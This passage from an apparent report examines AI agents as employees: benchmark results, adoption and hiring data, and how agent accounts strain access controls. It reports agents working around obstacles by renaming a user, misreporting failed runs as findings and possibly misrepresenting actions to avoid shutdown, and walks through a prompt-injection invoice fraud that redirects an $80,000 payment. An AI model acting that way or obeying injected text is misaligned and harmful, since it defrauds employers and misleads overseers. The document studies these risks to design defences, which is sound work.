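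An agent also has to know when to ask for help and whom to ask. One agent in *TheAgentCompany* could not find the right colleague on the chat service, so it renamed another user to match. Another asked whom on the team it should meet next, received a name, then stopped without contacting that person. Current models may well avoid such crude mistakes, but an agent in any job could still work around an obstacle instead of reporting it, and this gets more dangerous as the agent's access grows. An accounts payable agent, for example, could edit a supplier's record to match a doubtful invoice.

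Agents are also poor judges of their own work. In Epoch's trial, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. TechRadar reports a similar problem at OpenAI, where assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. A firm therefore has to check the work an agent reports as finished, as well as the work it reports it could not do.

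The hardest weakness to fix may be that AI agents give in to pressure from customers and colleagues. Claudius lost money on tungsten cubes because people talked it into bad deals. Those people were colleagues having fun, and they could take no more than a small shop's stock. Better models and tools made the shop profitable but didn't remove the problem, which The Decoder attributes partly to agents being too friendly when they have no strict guidelines. Firm rules, such as a ban on selling below cost, can help with predictable requests. They help less when somebody has a plausible reason for an exception, as suppliers who want early payment often do.

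## What firms have deployed and what hiring data show

Epoch AI found that no model it tried met its standard for an employee, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. Companies have still deployed agents, mostly in narrow roles with people closely involved. Agents on one large platform now process about 600 times as much text as they did in the month of Clinton's interview. Vacancies have grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI, though AI may not be the only reason. Clinton's forecast was partly right, and was most accurate about access.

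### How much companies use agents

Commercial agents at the end of 2026 include coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, customer-service agents such as Salesforce's Agentforce, and back-office agents such as Microsoft's Payables Agent. Microsoft also offers directory accounts, mailboxes and places on the organisation chart for agents, which would let an agent pass for a member of staff.

Some of the best evidence of how much work such agents do comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenRouter's records of about two quadrillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. They count a token as agentic if it belongs to a response that ends with a call to an outside tool, for example to query a database, run code or change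 a file.

| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| April 2025 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 7.2% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 49.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

Between April 2025 and April 2026, the year Clinton's forecast covered, agentic use grew about 82-fold while total use grew 11-fold. Most of the rise in the agentic share came after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 and a model that could work longer on its own.

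Token counts make agents look more common than they are, because an agent uses far more text than a chatbot. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, agent tasks such as carrying out a workflow made up 33% of tokens and coding another 33%. But the average agent request used about 48,000 tokens and the average coding request 61,000, compared with about 9,500 for other requests. These figures imply that agent tasks and coding together made up about a quarter of requests.

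The definition is also broad, since a model that looks up one record while a person waits counts as agentic. OpenRouter handles roughly 2% of the world's token use, and its customers, who want to choose among hundreds of models, are probably more technical than most. The data are good evidence that agent use grew very quickly, but they do not measure how many agents have a continuing role in a company.

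Companies' reports to investors suggest much slower adoption. Borri and colleagues searched the business and management sections of US listed companies' annual and quarterly reports, leaving out statements about risks and future plans. In an average six-month period, 27% of companies wrote at least one sentence about using or adopting AI, but only 5.5% mentioned AI agents. The averages include 2025, so current figures are probably higher. A company may also use coding agents heavily without mentioning them in its annual report.

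By the middle of 2026, most firms had reported little measurable impact from AI, according to the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who surveyed nearly 6,000 executives with his colleagues. His comment appears in a press release from Upwork (2026), a freelance marketplace that he advises.

### What happened to Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, uses agents for customer support and programming. According to LatestLY's *Salesforce Layoffs 2026* (2026), its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that AI tools had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. ITPro's *‘They’re more productive than ever’* reports that he put the cut at roughly 50%, although a drop from 9,000 to 5,000 is 44%.

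Salesforce's own statement is more restrained. In People Matters' *Salesforce says fewer support roles needed as AI cuts workload, redeploys employees*, a spokesperson said support cases had declined since the company put its agent on its help site, so "we no longer need to actively backfill support engineer roles". The spokesperson said Salesforce had also moved "hundreds of employees" into professional services, sales and customer success.

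A few hundred transfers can't account for 4,000 fewer support staff. Even if 1,000 people moved, Salesforce must have eliminated about 3,000 other positions by dismissing people or not replacing those who left. The spokesperson's remark about backfilling suggests that people left and were not replaced, but it doesn't include a number. LatestLY's *Salesforce Layoffs Update* describes all of the roughly 4,000 roles as part of a planned redeployment in September 2025. That would fit the spokesperson's account only if Salesforce moved many more people than "hundreds", and the article includes a note that it lacks official confirmation.

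Salesforce therefore seems to need far fewer people in support, but its statements do not show that an AI replaced 4,000 employees. It has also cut jobs that its agents were not obviously doing. In February 2026 it reportedly laid off almost 1,000 people, including some of the team that builds Agentforce.

In engineering, AI has so far affected hiring. Benioff said he had kept the number of engineers "mostly flat", at about 15,000, because AI had made them more productive, while he hired 20% more account executives to explain the technology to customers. By June 2026, Salesforce planned to hire no additional software engineers the following year, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026). Benioff credited a 30% rise in productivity and said, as an example, that his engineers had used Claude Code to complete a 231-day migration of software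 between systems in 13 days.

That migration went about 18 times as fast as expected, if the 231 days were an estimate of how long it would otherwise have taken. The gap between 18 times and 30% resembles what METR found at Anthropic, where staff reported very large gains in their own work but the company's overall progress only doubled. A migration suits an agent unusually well because engineers can check whether the software works afterwards, a test that much of their other work lacks.

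### Whether these agents count as AI employees

Salesforce's support agent passes one of the five tests fairly clearly because it has a continuing role, though a narrow one. Each customer's question is a separate task, as each invoice is for Microsoft's Payables Agent, so the agent can run all year without ever working undirected for weeks. Salesforce's statements to the press covered case numbers and staffing. They do not show whether the agent learns from earlier cases, what its account can access, or who is responsible for its mistakes.

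Claude Code's work on the migration was almost the opposite case. The project lasted nearly two weeks, long enough for the test of undirected work if the agent ran mostly alone. But it was a single project with an end, and Salesforce's engineers were there to direct the work. The agent did not become responsible for the system after moving it, whereas an engineer on the team might have.

Microsoft's "agentic users" are the closest in design to a fully autonomous AI employee, since each has its own account, a sponsor and some form of memory. The design doesn't show whether customers let these agents work for weeks on changing duties.

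Some companies have let agents act for them before the agents could finish the work. *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) reports that clients' agents have posted job advertisements on Upwork for people to do tasks the agents could not complete. Hayden Brown, Upwork's chief executive, said the agents were not having much success. Still, an agent that recognises its limits and looks for help is behaving more like a good employee than the agents in *TheAgentCompany* that gave up or renamed a colleague. But looking for help in this way also means that an agent can approach strangers on its employer's behalf.

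### Agents and job advertisements

If agents were taking over jobs on a large scale, companies that benefit from them should be hiring fewer people. Borri and colleagues tested this with 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed US companies. Few companies disclose how much they use agents, so the researchers inferred each company's exposure from its share price. For each company they estimated

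*r* = α + β*F* + γ*m* + ε

where *r* is the weekly return on the company's shares, *F* is that week's growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter, *m* is the return on the whole stock market (both returns are measured above the return on a safe asset), and ε is whatever the other terms do not explain. The coefficient β, which they call the agentic beta, is high if the shares tend to do well in weeks when the use of agents grows quickly. The researchers re-estimated it every month from the previous 26 weeks, then checked whether companies with a high beta went on to advertise fewer jobs.

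A company with a beta one standard deviation above average had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The researchers then fixed each company's beta at its value just before the release of Claude Code 2.0 and tracked its job advertisements afterward. Over the next six months, a beta one standard deviation higher was associated with 4.7% lower growth, or about 16 fewer advertisements a month for a company that posts 334, the sample average.

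Several details suggest that agents contributed to the fall in advertisements. Exposure to agents had no significant relation to advertisements before the release, and the gap appeared in every month from October 2025. Exposure to AI in general did not predict fewer advertisements once the researchers controlled for exposure to agents. Advertisements fell mainly for less senior jobs, with no significant effect on senior ones, and advertised wages did not decline.

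Exposure is still measured indirectly, by a beta based on 26 weekly share returns. This is a noisy summary of what investors believe, and investors may be wrong about which companies will benefit. Borri and colleagues checked the measure against companies' later reports and found that one standard deviation more exposure raised the chance of a company mentioning AI agents by 1.4 percentage points, a real but modest connection. The largest estimated effect on job advertisements was 7.5%, in the health industry, where one would not expect a coding agent to reduce hiring first. Something else that affected the same companies in the autumn of 2025 could also have produced the pattern.

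European data show a similar gap between occupations. The credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, a French research group, compared vacancies registered with France's public employment service before and after the launch of ChatGPT. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that in France, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies by the third quarter of 2026, compared with less exposed jobs in the same sector. The figure was 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden. French vacancies in accounting and management, law, IT and several other fields were 20% to 35% below what sector trends would suggest.

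The French gap appeared in the third quarter of 2023. OpenRouter recorded almost no agentic use as late as January 2025, so AI employees cannot have caused the early part of the gap. Chatbots might have caused it, as might employers' expectations about AI or a reversal of the heavy post-pandemic hiring of office workers. Coface and its partner do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI.

### The dispute over young workers

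Researchers disagree about whether the slowdown affects mainly young people. Borri and colleagues cite a payroll study by Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which found weaker employment growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Dagens PS's *AI:s framfart märks redan i Sverige* (2026) reports that Swedish research found a similar pattern. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell relative to other occupations at the same employer, with no such fall among older staff.

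Comparing people at the same employer helps test whether young workers fared worse because they were concentrated at struggling companies. If so, their colleagues in other occupations should have suffered too. But the comparison can't rule out causes specific to an occupation. For example, employers who hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would later hire fewer of them, with or without AI.

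The French figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that young workers are affected most. The slowdown in exposed jobs was 14% where employers asked for less than a year's experience, 19.4% (the largest) for one to two years, and 16% for more than four, but these differences were not statistically significant. Borri and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant fall in jobs that asked for at least six years. Part of the disagreement may come from the categories, since the top French group starts at four years and so includes many people whom the American data would count as less experienced. The studies also differ in whether they measure job advertisements or payrolls. If a company stopped advertising for experienced accountants but kept all those it had, payroll records would show a much smaller effect.

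Dagens PS reports that TRR, a Swedish organisation that helps white-collar workers who lose their jobs, saw no sign in the spring that AI was behind the redundancies it handled. Aurélien Duthoit of Coface suggests that, instead of making people redundant, companies may be postponing recruitment or not replacing people who leave, as Salesforce says it has done in support.

### Freelance work

The effect of AI should show up in freelance marketplaces sooner than in payrolls, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer just doesn't place the next order. Freelance marketplaces are also the closest match to the Remote Labor Index, which got most of its projects from freelancers on Upwork.

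Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history, ratings and other signs of skill became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This is probably because clients now expect acceptable work from a cheaper freelancer who uses AI, so they have less reason to pay for experience.

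More recent counts show larger declines, but their comparisons are less careful. According to Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), a Chinese news report, Upwork's management told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing activity on contracts worth $500 or less. The data company Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that new projects had fallen in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%.

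The whole market fell by 19.1% in that half-year, so much of the drop in entry-level projects may be unrelated to how easily AI can do them. The $500 threshold is more informative, since the median project on the Remote Labor Index cost $200, well within the range where Upwork noticed the effect. Fable 5.2 was released too late to have contributed to any of these declines. The best agents at the time still failed most such projects, which suggests that many clients were using AI for simpler work than the index contains, or were doing the work themselves with an AI assistant.

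Some freelance work has grown. Upwork reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. In professional services where experts use AI, volume rose by 72% and earnings by 22%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in this result, since Upwork earns money from freelancers and OpenAI from the tools they use. The result is still consistent with the independent finding of a 7% fall in exposed categories, because demand can shrink for routine work while growing for work that combines AI with expertise.

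### Why fewer vacancies do not show that an AI holds a job

An unadvertised position looks the same in hiring data whether an AI has taken it over or the company has left it unfilled for another reason. If a clerk leaves an accounts payable team of five and the finance manager does not advertise the job, the four remaining clerks might be finishing sooner because they use an AI assistant to read invoices. The manager might be waiting because they expect to buy an agent next year. Or an AI might have taken over the position, with the company giving an agent the clerk's duties, an account and a mailbox.

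Salesforce's engineers are an example of the first case, since 15,000 people are doing more work and the company has hired nobody extra. Borri and colleagues found a possible sign of the same pattern in job advertisements. Exposure had little effect on advertisements that expected applicants to use AI tools, while growth in the rest was 5.2% lower. Companies still seem to want people who can work with AI, although advertisements that expected this were only 2.3% of the total.

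The estimates also compare some companies or occupations with others, so they can't be added up into a number of jobs that AI has taken. The comparison would miss a drop in hiring that agents caused equally everywhere, and it would show an effect if work moved from one group of companies to another, even if total employment had not changed. Research by Hampole and others, cited by Borri and colleagues, found that companies that adopt AI need less of the work exposed to it but also grow and reassign staff, which offsets much of the effect on employment.

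Hiring data can also undercount AI employees. A company could create one to chase small debts that nobody had time for, without changing its hiring. That AI employee would not appear in vacancy data, but its account would matter as much to the company's security as any other.

### How Clinton's forecast turned out

The year covered by Clinton's forecast ended in April 2026. Each part of the forecast can be checked against what existed by then, using the weaker wording that virtual employees would begin to appear.

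| Part of the forecast | Evidence by April 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Own accounts and passwords | Microsoft had announced agents with directory identities, email addresses and chat accounts, but its agent accounts cannot have passwords | Right about accounts, wrong about passwords |
| Own memories | Agents could keep notes, and Microsoft described its agents as learning from interactions | Partly right |
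| Own roles in the company | Agents had continuing but narrow roles, such as customer support at Salesforce | Partly right |
| Far more autonomy than in 2025 | METR's 50% time horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | Right about ability, less so about use |
| Presence on company networks | Companies were using agents in support and programming, and over half of OpenRouter's tokens were agentic | Right for agents, unproven for complete AI employees |

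The verdict on memory is the least certain. An agent that stores notes fits Clinton's wording, but an employee's memory is valuable because it improves their work, and Epoch's tests suggest that AI still struggles to learn from experience. The verdict on autonomy depends on whether one judges what the models could do or what companies allowed them to do. Models could work alone for much longer than they could a year earlier, but many commercial products still stopped for a person's approval.

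A year after the forecast was made, Futurism called it "dead wrong". The article argued that agents were struggling, citing security failures, publicity stunts and a study claiming that agents could never be reliable. It also said that coding tools slowed engineers down, that Dario Amodei's separate prediction about AI writing 90% of code had failed, and that executives at AI companies profit from such claims.

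Most of these points are about how well agents work, and Clinton made no prediction about that. The article also treats "agentic AI" as another name for his virtual employees. If they are the same thing, the forecast plainly came true, because companies were already using agents by April 2026, and even the security failures suggest that agents had access to something worth protecting. The evidence on coding was also becoming dated, since METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers came from tools of early 2025.

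Futurism has a stronger case if a virtual employee must combine all the parts of the forecast and do a whole job. The closest documented case by that date was a shop run by Claude models in an experiment by Anthropic, which built them. METR heard in the autumn of 2026 that even at Anthropic, AI still contributed to research mainly as an assistant.

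## Which security assumptions an AI employee breaks

Security staff wrote the rules for company accounts with people and ordinary programs in mind. An AI employee resembles both, and several of the rules stop working when a firm gives it an account. Some fail however the firm sets up the account, while others fail only under particular designs, such as letting an agent borrow a person's login or letting copies of one model approve each other's work.

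### How firms control people and programs

Before a new payables clerk starts work, the firm checks documents to confirm the person's identity, a step known as identity proofing. This is where its control over the clerk begins. According to McNeely's *How to manage the employees that don’t clock in*, a new entry in the personnel system then triggers the creation of an account, the firm gives the clerk a role with suitable permissions, and a manager is on record as responsible.

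To log in, the clerk confirms that identity with something they know, such as a password, and often also with a device such as a phone or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. Under the rule of least privilege, an account gets only the access its current work needs, so the clerk can open the ledger but not the payroll. Separation of duties divides risky processes between people, so that whoever adds a supplier cannot also pay it. Systems log each action under the account's name, and an auditor can later ask the clerk to explain it. When the clerk resigns, the firm closes the account.

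Firms also have many non-human identities, which are accounts or credentials that belong to software. One might belong to a program that copies exchange rates into the ledger every night. An administrator creates the account and gives the program a key and access to two systems. The account's main safeguard is that its behavior is predictable, so if it ever opens a supplier contract, either the program is faulty or someone has stolen the key.

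An AI employee does a clerk's work but enters the company the way software does. McNeely, chief technology officer of the identity-security company Delinea, points out that developers create agents or buy them as part of a platform, often with no central record, manager or leaving date. Companies also can't rely on an agent to be as predictable as ordinary software, because its duties change. Booth and colleagues asked the public how a company can apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

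Even identity proofing has no close equivalent for AI employees. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This would catch tampering with the software, but it would not show that the agent will behave as it did last month, because the same code can act differently once the agent has stored new notes or received a misleading email.

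### Who is acting, and whether it is normal

Investigators assume that each account has one user. If the log shows that a clerk's account changed a supplier record, they ask the clerk. Samantha Rule, security chief at the investment firm Ninety One, says in ITWeb's *Evolving, 'thinking' AI agents create new attack surface* that an employee might bring in a homemade agent and give it their own username and password. The log then records the agent's actions as the employee's.

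A successful login doesn't prove that a human is using the account. Persona (2026), an identity-verification company, notes that an agent can pass all three kinds of login check if a person legitimately delegates them. Activity patterns don't necessarily distinguish a legitimate agent from an intruder. ITWeb's *Businesses battle security gap amid AI-driven attacks* gives the example of an executive whose agent sends hundreds of chat messages a day. A criminal with the executive's stolen login could produce the same pattern.

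The assumption that a log shows who acted fails only when an agent uses a person's login or several agents share a key. If each agent has its own account, the log shows which agent acted, but it may not show who requested the action. The request could have come from the agent's manager, another employee, another agent or a stranger's email. Firms also need to record the source of each request, which they rarely have to do for a human clerk, who can remember it.

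Security software that detects anomalies also depends on accounts behaving fairly consistently. It learns which systems an account normally uses, at what hours and how heavily, and raises an alert when the account departs from that pattern. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may act differently even when it receives apparently identical prompts, because model output is partly random and the agent's surroundings change. The AI supplier may also replace the underlying model, which could change the agent's behaviour while its account stays the same.

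Alerts for unusual access become less useful as an agent's job gets broader. An agent that only drafts invoices uses the same few systems every day, so an alert is useful if it opens the payroll. An agent in charge of accounts payable has good reasons to look at contracts one week and delivery records the next. The firm can set its alerts to ignore such changes and miss some attacks, or keep them sensitive and have staff investigate a lot of ordinary work.

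### Instructions and punishment

If an invoice contains the sentence "update our bank details before paying", a clerk understands that the request comes from the supplier and not from the clerk's manager. A language model receives the manager's instructions and the invoice text as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train the model to give some sources priority, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends arranging an agent's input in a clear hierarchy of instructions. But training only makes the right response more likely and doesn't guarantee it.

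Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Changing the agent's account doesn't remove the weakness, because the confusion occurs inside the model. A firm can avoid most of the danger by giving the agent only text written by trusted staff. That might work for an agent that formats internal reports, but not for a payables agent.

Fraudsters deceive human clerks too, often with the same story about a new bank account, but they have to make the request look genuine to a person. An attack on an agent might use text that a person would find absurd or could not see, such as white letters on a white page. If it works on one agent, it may also work on every other firm's agent that runs on the same model with similar instructions.

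Firms also rely on the threat of punishment, though it isn't listed in their security settings. A clerk who steals may lose a salary, a career and their freedom, but an agent that hacked the company's systems, as in Clinton's example, would have no salary or career to lose. Its employer can disable it to prevent more harm, but the threat of being disabled may not deter it. That threat might even backfire, since the Australian Signals Directorate says an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown.

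Agents also lack some of the motives that punishment exists to counter, such as gambling debts or a desire for personal gain. An agent is more likely to cause harm by misunderstanding its task, taking a harmful shortcut, or following an outsider's instructions. Punishment can still influence the people around it. A finance manager who is accountable for an agent has a reason to restrict its access, and a contract can make the supplier pay for certain failures. These incentives lead people to take precautions before the agent acts, so they are weak when nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

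### Speed and second approvals

Many security teams wait for an alert, investigate it and then decide whether to block the account. This works well enough when the person under investigation can do only limited damage in an hour. Suppose a clerk releases one payment every three minutes and an AI agent releases one every three seconds. If stopping a fraud takes an hour, the clerk can make 20 bad payments and the agent can make 1,200.

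A firm can slow an agent down, for example by releasing payments once a day or capping their number and total value. Suppliers often wait weeks for their money, so a delay of a few hours does little harm in accounts payable. Delay does more harm where the firm uses an agent for its speed, such as in responding to a cyberattack. The assumption that employees work at human speed therefore fails only when the firm lets an agent act at full speed on something that is hard to undo.

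Separation of duties depends on a different assumption, that two approvers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Say that each approver misses a fraudulent invoice with probability *p*, and that the correlation between their mistakes is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each approver misses 10% of fraudulent invoices and their mistakes are independent, 1% of fraudulent invoices get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 5.5% get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% do, and the second approval adds nothing.

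Two copies of one model are likely to make many of the same errors, especially if they read the same documents and have similar instructions. An attacker makes this worse by searching for text that fools the model. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The agency gives no figures on how often copies of a model fail together, so a firm cannot assume that three approvals from copies of the same model are much safer than one.

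Using different models should help, though they may share some weaknesses because developers train them on similar data. A fixed rule in ordinary software, such as a ban on paying unconfirmed accounts, is more independent because injected text cannot override it. A human approver may not be independent in practice. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. A finance manager who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice will also miss whatever the agent left out.

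### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use a human employee's login. The employee types in a password or runs the agent on a computer where they have already signed in. The agent can then do anything the employee can, including tasks that have nothing to do with its work. Giving one agent two people's logins is worse, because it could prepare a payment under one person's name and approve it under the other's.

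Delegated access gives the agent some of a particular person's permissions without the password. The common standard for this is OAuth 2.0. The person signs in and agrees to specific permissions, such as reading invoices, and an authorisation server issues a token. The agent presents the token to the accounting system, which checks that it is valid, has not expired and covers the requested action. If *U* is the set of things the person may do and *S* is the set that the token covers, the agent may do only what is in both:

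*E* = *U* ∩ *S*

A token can still grant too much access or last too long. NIST points out that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. Other standards tie the token to a secret key that the agent holds, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

The third way is to give the agent its own account, with permissions that an administrator sets. This suits Clinton's idea of an AI employee best, because the agent can keep the same mailbox and duties when its manager changes.

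| | Borrowed login | Delegated token | Own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose name appears in the log | The person's | The person's and, if the system records it, the agent's | The agent's |
| Most the agent can do | Everything the person can | The part of the person's access that the token covers | Whatever the administrator grants |
| How the firm stops it | Change the person's password and end open sessions | Cancel the token | Disable the account |
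| If the person leaves | The agent loses access when the account closes | The firm should cancel the token, and the agent's work stops | The agent continues, perhaps with nobody responsible |

The borrowed login is the worst choice for almost any firm, and its only advantage is convenience. Choosing between delegation and giving the agent its own account is harder. Delegation works well when an agent helps one person for an afternoon. It is awkward for an agent that runs accounts payable for months, because the token must keep renewing while the person is asleep or on holiday, and the agent's access depends on that person's job. Giving the agent its own account solves those problems, but the account can accumulate permissions and needs an owner who will notice when it is no longer useful.

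NIST favours giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them. A firm could combine an agent's own account with authority delegated by a person. A payables agent, for example, would use its own account to read invoices but need a short-lived token from a named manager for anything unusual. The log would show both which agent acted and who authorised it.

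### The confused deputy

An agent with its own account may have more access than the person who gives it instructions. That person can use the agent to do things they could not do directly. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to misuse authority it holds for a legitimate purpose.

The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes it with inessential details changed. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a program the computer can run, had permission to write files in its directory, SYSX, so that it could record statistics about its use. Customers could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One customer gave it the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let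 it overwrite the file.

The customer had no authority to change the billing file, and the compiler did not need to change it. The compiler's authority came from both the customer and Tymshare, and it could not specify which authority it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between them, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred to use "capabilities". A capability identifies a particular file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would get one for the statistics file from Tymshare and another for the output file from the customer. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

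The Australian Signals Directorate gives a modern example. An agent that installs security updates has broad permission to change files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, deleting the record of network traffic, because its own permissions allow it.

Confused deputies can also leak information. If a payables agent can read legal contracts, an employee who can't might ask it how much the firm pays its lawyers. Booth and colleagues raise a subtler case, in which an agent combines data from several sources into an answer more sensitive than any of them. Checking the employee's permission for each source might not be enough to prevent that.

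Delegated access helps because the agent cannot exceed the permissions of the person it is acting for. Capabilities help for the same reason, and a firm can approximate them with a token that covers one invoice and expires when the work is done. Neither fully solves the problem for a language model. Tymshare's compiler always used the customer's file name for the same purpose, so its programmers could fix the code that handled it. But an agent chooses which permission to use after reading text that may come from an attacker. If it is legitimately allowed to read an email and pay an invoice, the email can influence the payment.

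### The invoice agent in full

Suppose a firm puts an agent in charge of accounts payable and gives it several permissions, each reasonable for the job. The agent needs to read the mailbox where invoices arrive and to see orders, delivery records and supplier records. The firm also lets it update suppliers' bank details, since suppliers sometimes change banks, and release payments when invoices are due.

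A fraudster learns that the firm owes a packaging supplier $80,000 and emails a PDF that looks like a routine invoice but contains a message to the agent that the supplier has moved to a new bank. The agent treats this message as an instruction and changes the bank details in the supplier's record. A few days later, the real invoice falls due. The agent correctly matches it to the order and delivery record, then sends the $80,000 to the fraudster's account.

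Nobody stole a password, and the agent never exceeded its permissions. The log shows an authorised account updating a supplier's payment details and paying a genuine invoice for the right amount. The firm may not discover the theft until the supplier asks why it has not been paid.

The table shows what one malicious email could achieve if the agent followed it, depending on which of the three permissions the agent has.

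| Read outside mail | Change bank details | Release payments | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Theft without anyone's help |
| Yes | Yes | No | Theft if whoever releases the payment does not check the account |
| Yes | No | Yes | No payment to a new account, but perhaps an early, duplicate or inflated payment to an existing supplier |
| Yes | No | No | A bad draft or request that someone else can reject |
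| No | Yes | Yes | Theft only if the text reaches the agent another way |

The second row is easy to overlook because a firm may assume it has separated the duties once the agent can no longer release payments. The person who releases them usually sees a list of familiar suppliers and correct amounts, and will complete the theft for the attacker if they don't know that a bank account has changed.

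The arrangement in the last row is not entirely safe either. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* describes a research agent that reads a malicious web page and passes poisoned instructions to a trusted financial agent. In accounts payable, the agent that reads email could pass on such instructions through a comment field in the ledger. Separate agents need a restricted connection, such as a form that accepts only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount.

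One way to prevent this theft is to split the three powers among different actors. The agent reads the mail, drafts invoices and can request a change of bank details but cannot make one. An employee calls the supplier on a number the firm had before the request, then enters the new details if the supplier confirms them. Ordinary payment software releases money only for approved invoices and only to confirmed accounts. A second employee approves the day's payments and sees a warning beside any supplier whose account has changed.

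A few smaller permissions could undo the split. If the agent can edit suppliers' telephone numbers, an attacker can get it to enter the attacker's own number first, and the employee will call that number for confirmation. If it can create new suppliers without review, the attacker doesn't need to change an existing one. The agent also must not have access to either employee's login. The firm could use a second agent instead of the first employee, but that agent would have to confirm the change with the supplier independently, because reading the original email would expose it to the same malicious text.

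The split adds fairly little work for staff because suppliers send invoices much more often than they change banks. The agent can still do most of the work, and staff make a telephone call only when an account changes. An attacker who fools the agent would also have to get past a person to redirect the $80,000. The split does not prevent every fraud, since a dishonest supplier could still bill for goods it never delivered, so the firm also needs to check invoices against orders and deliveries.

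### Whether the risk is new

That split isn't specific to AI, since firms have long had good reason to stop one clerk from changing a bank account and then paying it. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On this view, if a firm has a serious problem with agents, it already had a problem with how it managed access.

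Firms had many neglected software accounts before they used AI agents. NIST describes shared passwords, keys that never expire and overly broad permissions as the same issues that have troubled identity management for decades. In *AI agents are the new unmanaged endpoints*, Murphy cites a 2025 estimate that non-human identities outnumber human users by 82 to 1, and writes that security staff never reviewed most of them. Few of these identities could have been AI employees. The ratio depends on what counts as an identity, and Murphy works for Forcepoint, a security company with an interest in making the problem sound large.

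The *Businesses battle security gap* article says that existing controls on people, such as access rights and activity monitoring, "extend naturally" to agents if the controls can work at machine speed. That condition is hard for many firms to meet, since their controls depend on someone reading an alert.

Two experts in IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk* differ on how unusual agents are. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, rejects the idea of "rogue" models. She says an agent that behaves unexpectedly may have had an imprecise task or inadequate safeguards, which makes the people who deployed it responsible. Ram Bala, a professor at Santa Clara University, says agents are "very different computing systems" that require a different approach to security. Both can be right, because a firm can be responsible for a system that its usual controls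 do not fit.

The inherited-risk argument is strongest for borrowed logins, excessive permissions and forgotten accounts, which a firm could fix with methods it should already be using for people and programs. Speed is also a familiar problem, since ordinary software can already repeat a mistake thousands of times, although it can't choose a new action each time. The argument is weakest for the confusion between instructions and information, because better passwords and faster removal of old accounts don't stop an agent from following instructions written in an invoice. It also doesn't fit well with errors shared between copies of a model, because existing approval rules assume that each approver judges independently.

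A company's existing security weaknesses can become more dangerous when an agent inherits them. ITWeb's *Can we manage the risks posed by AI agents?* says that people often do not know how much their accounts allow, while agents quickly find out. NIST similarly warns that an agent looking for a way to reach its goal may exploit vulnerabilities or find abandoned credentials. A clerk might go ten years without noticing that an earlier job left them with permission to release payments. An agent with the clerk's login could find and use that permission on its first day.

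## Attacks that turn a company's AI agent against it

An attacker who wants to use an AI employee's access can mislead the agent or steal its credentials. In two public competitions, people made about two million attempts to mislead AI agents, and a little over 3% worked. Such attempts succeed far less often against the best models of 2026, but a firm's agent may read thousands of messages from outsiders. Criminals have also taken data on a large scale without misleading an agent.

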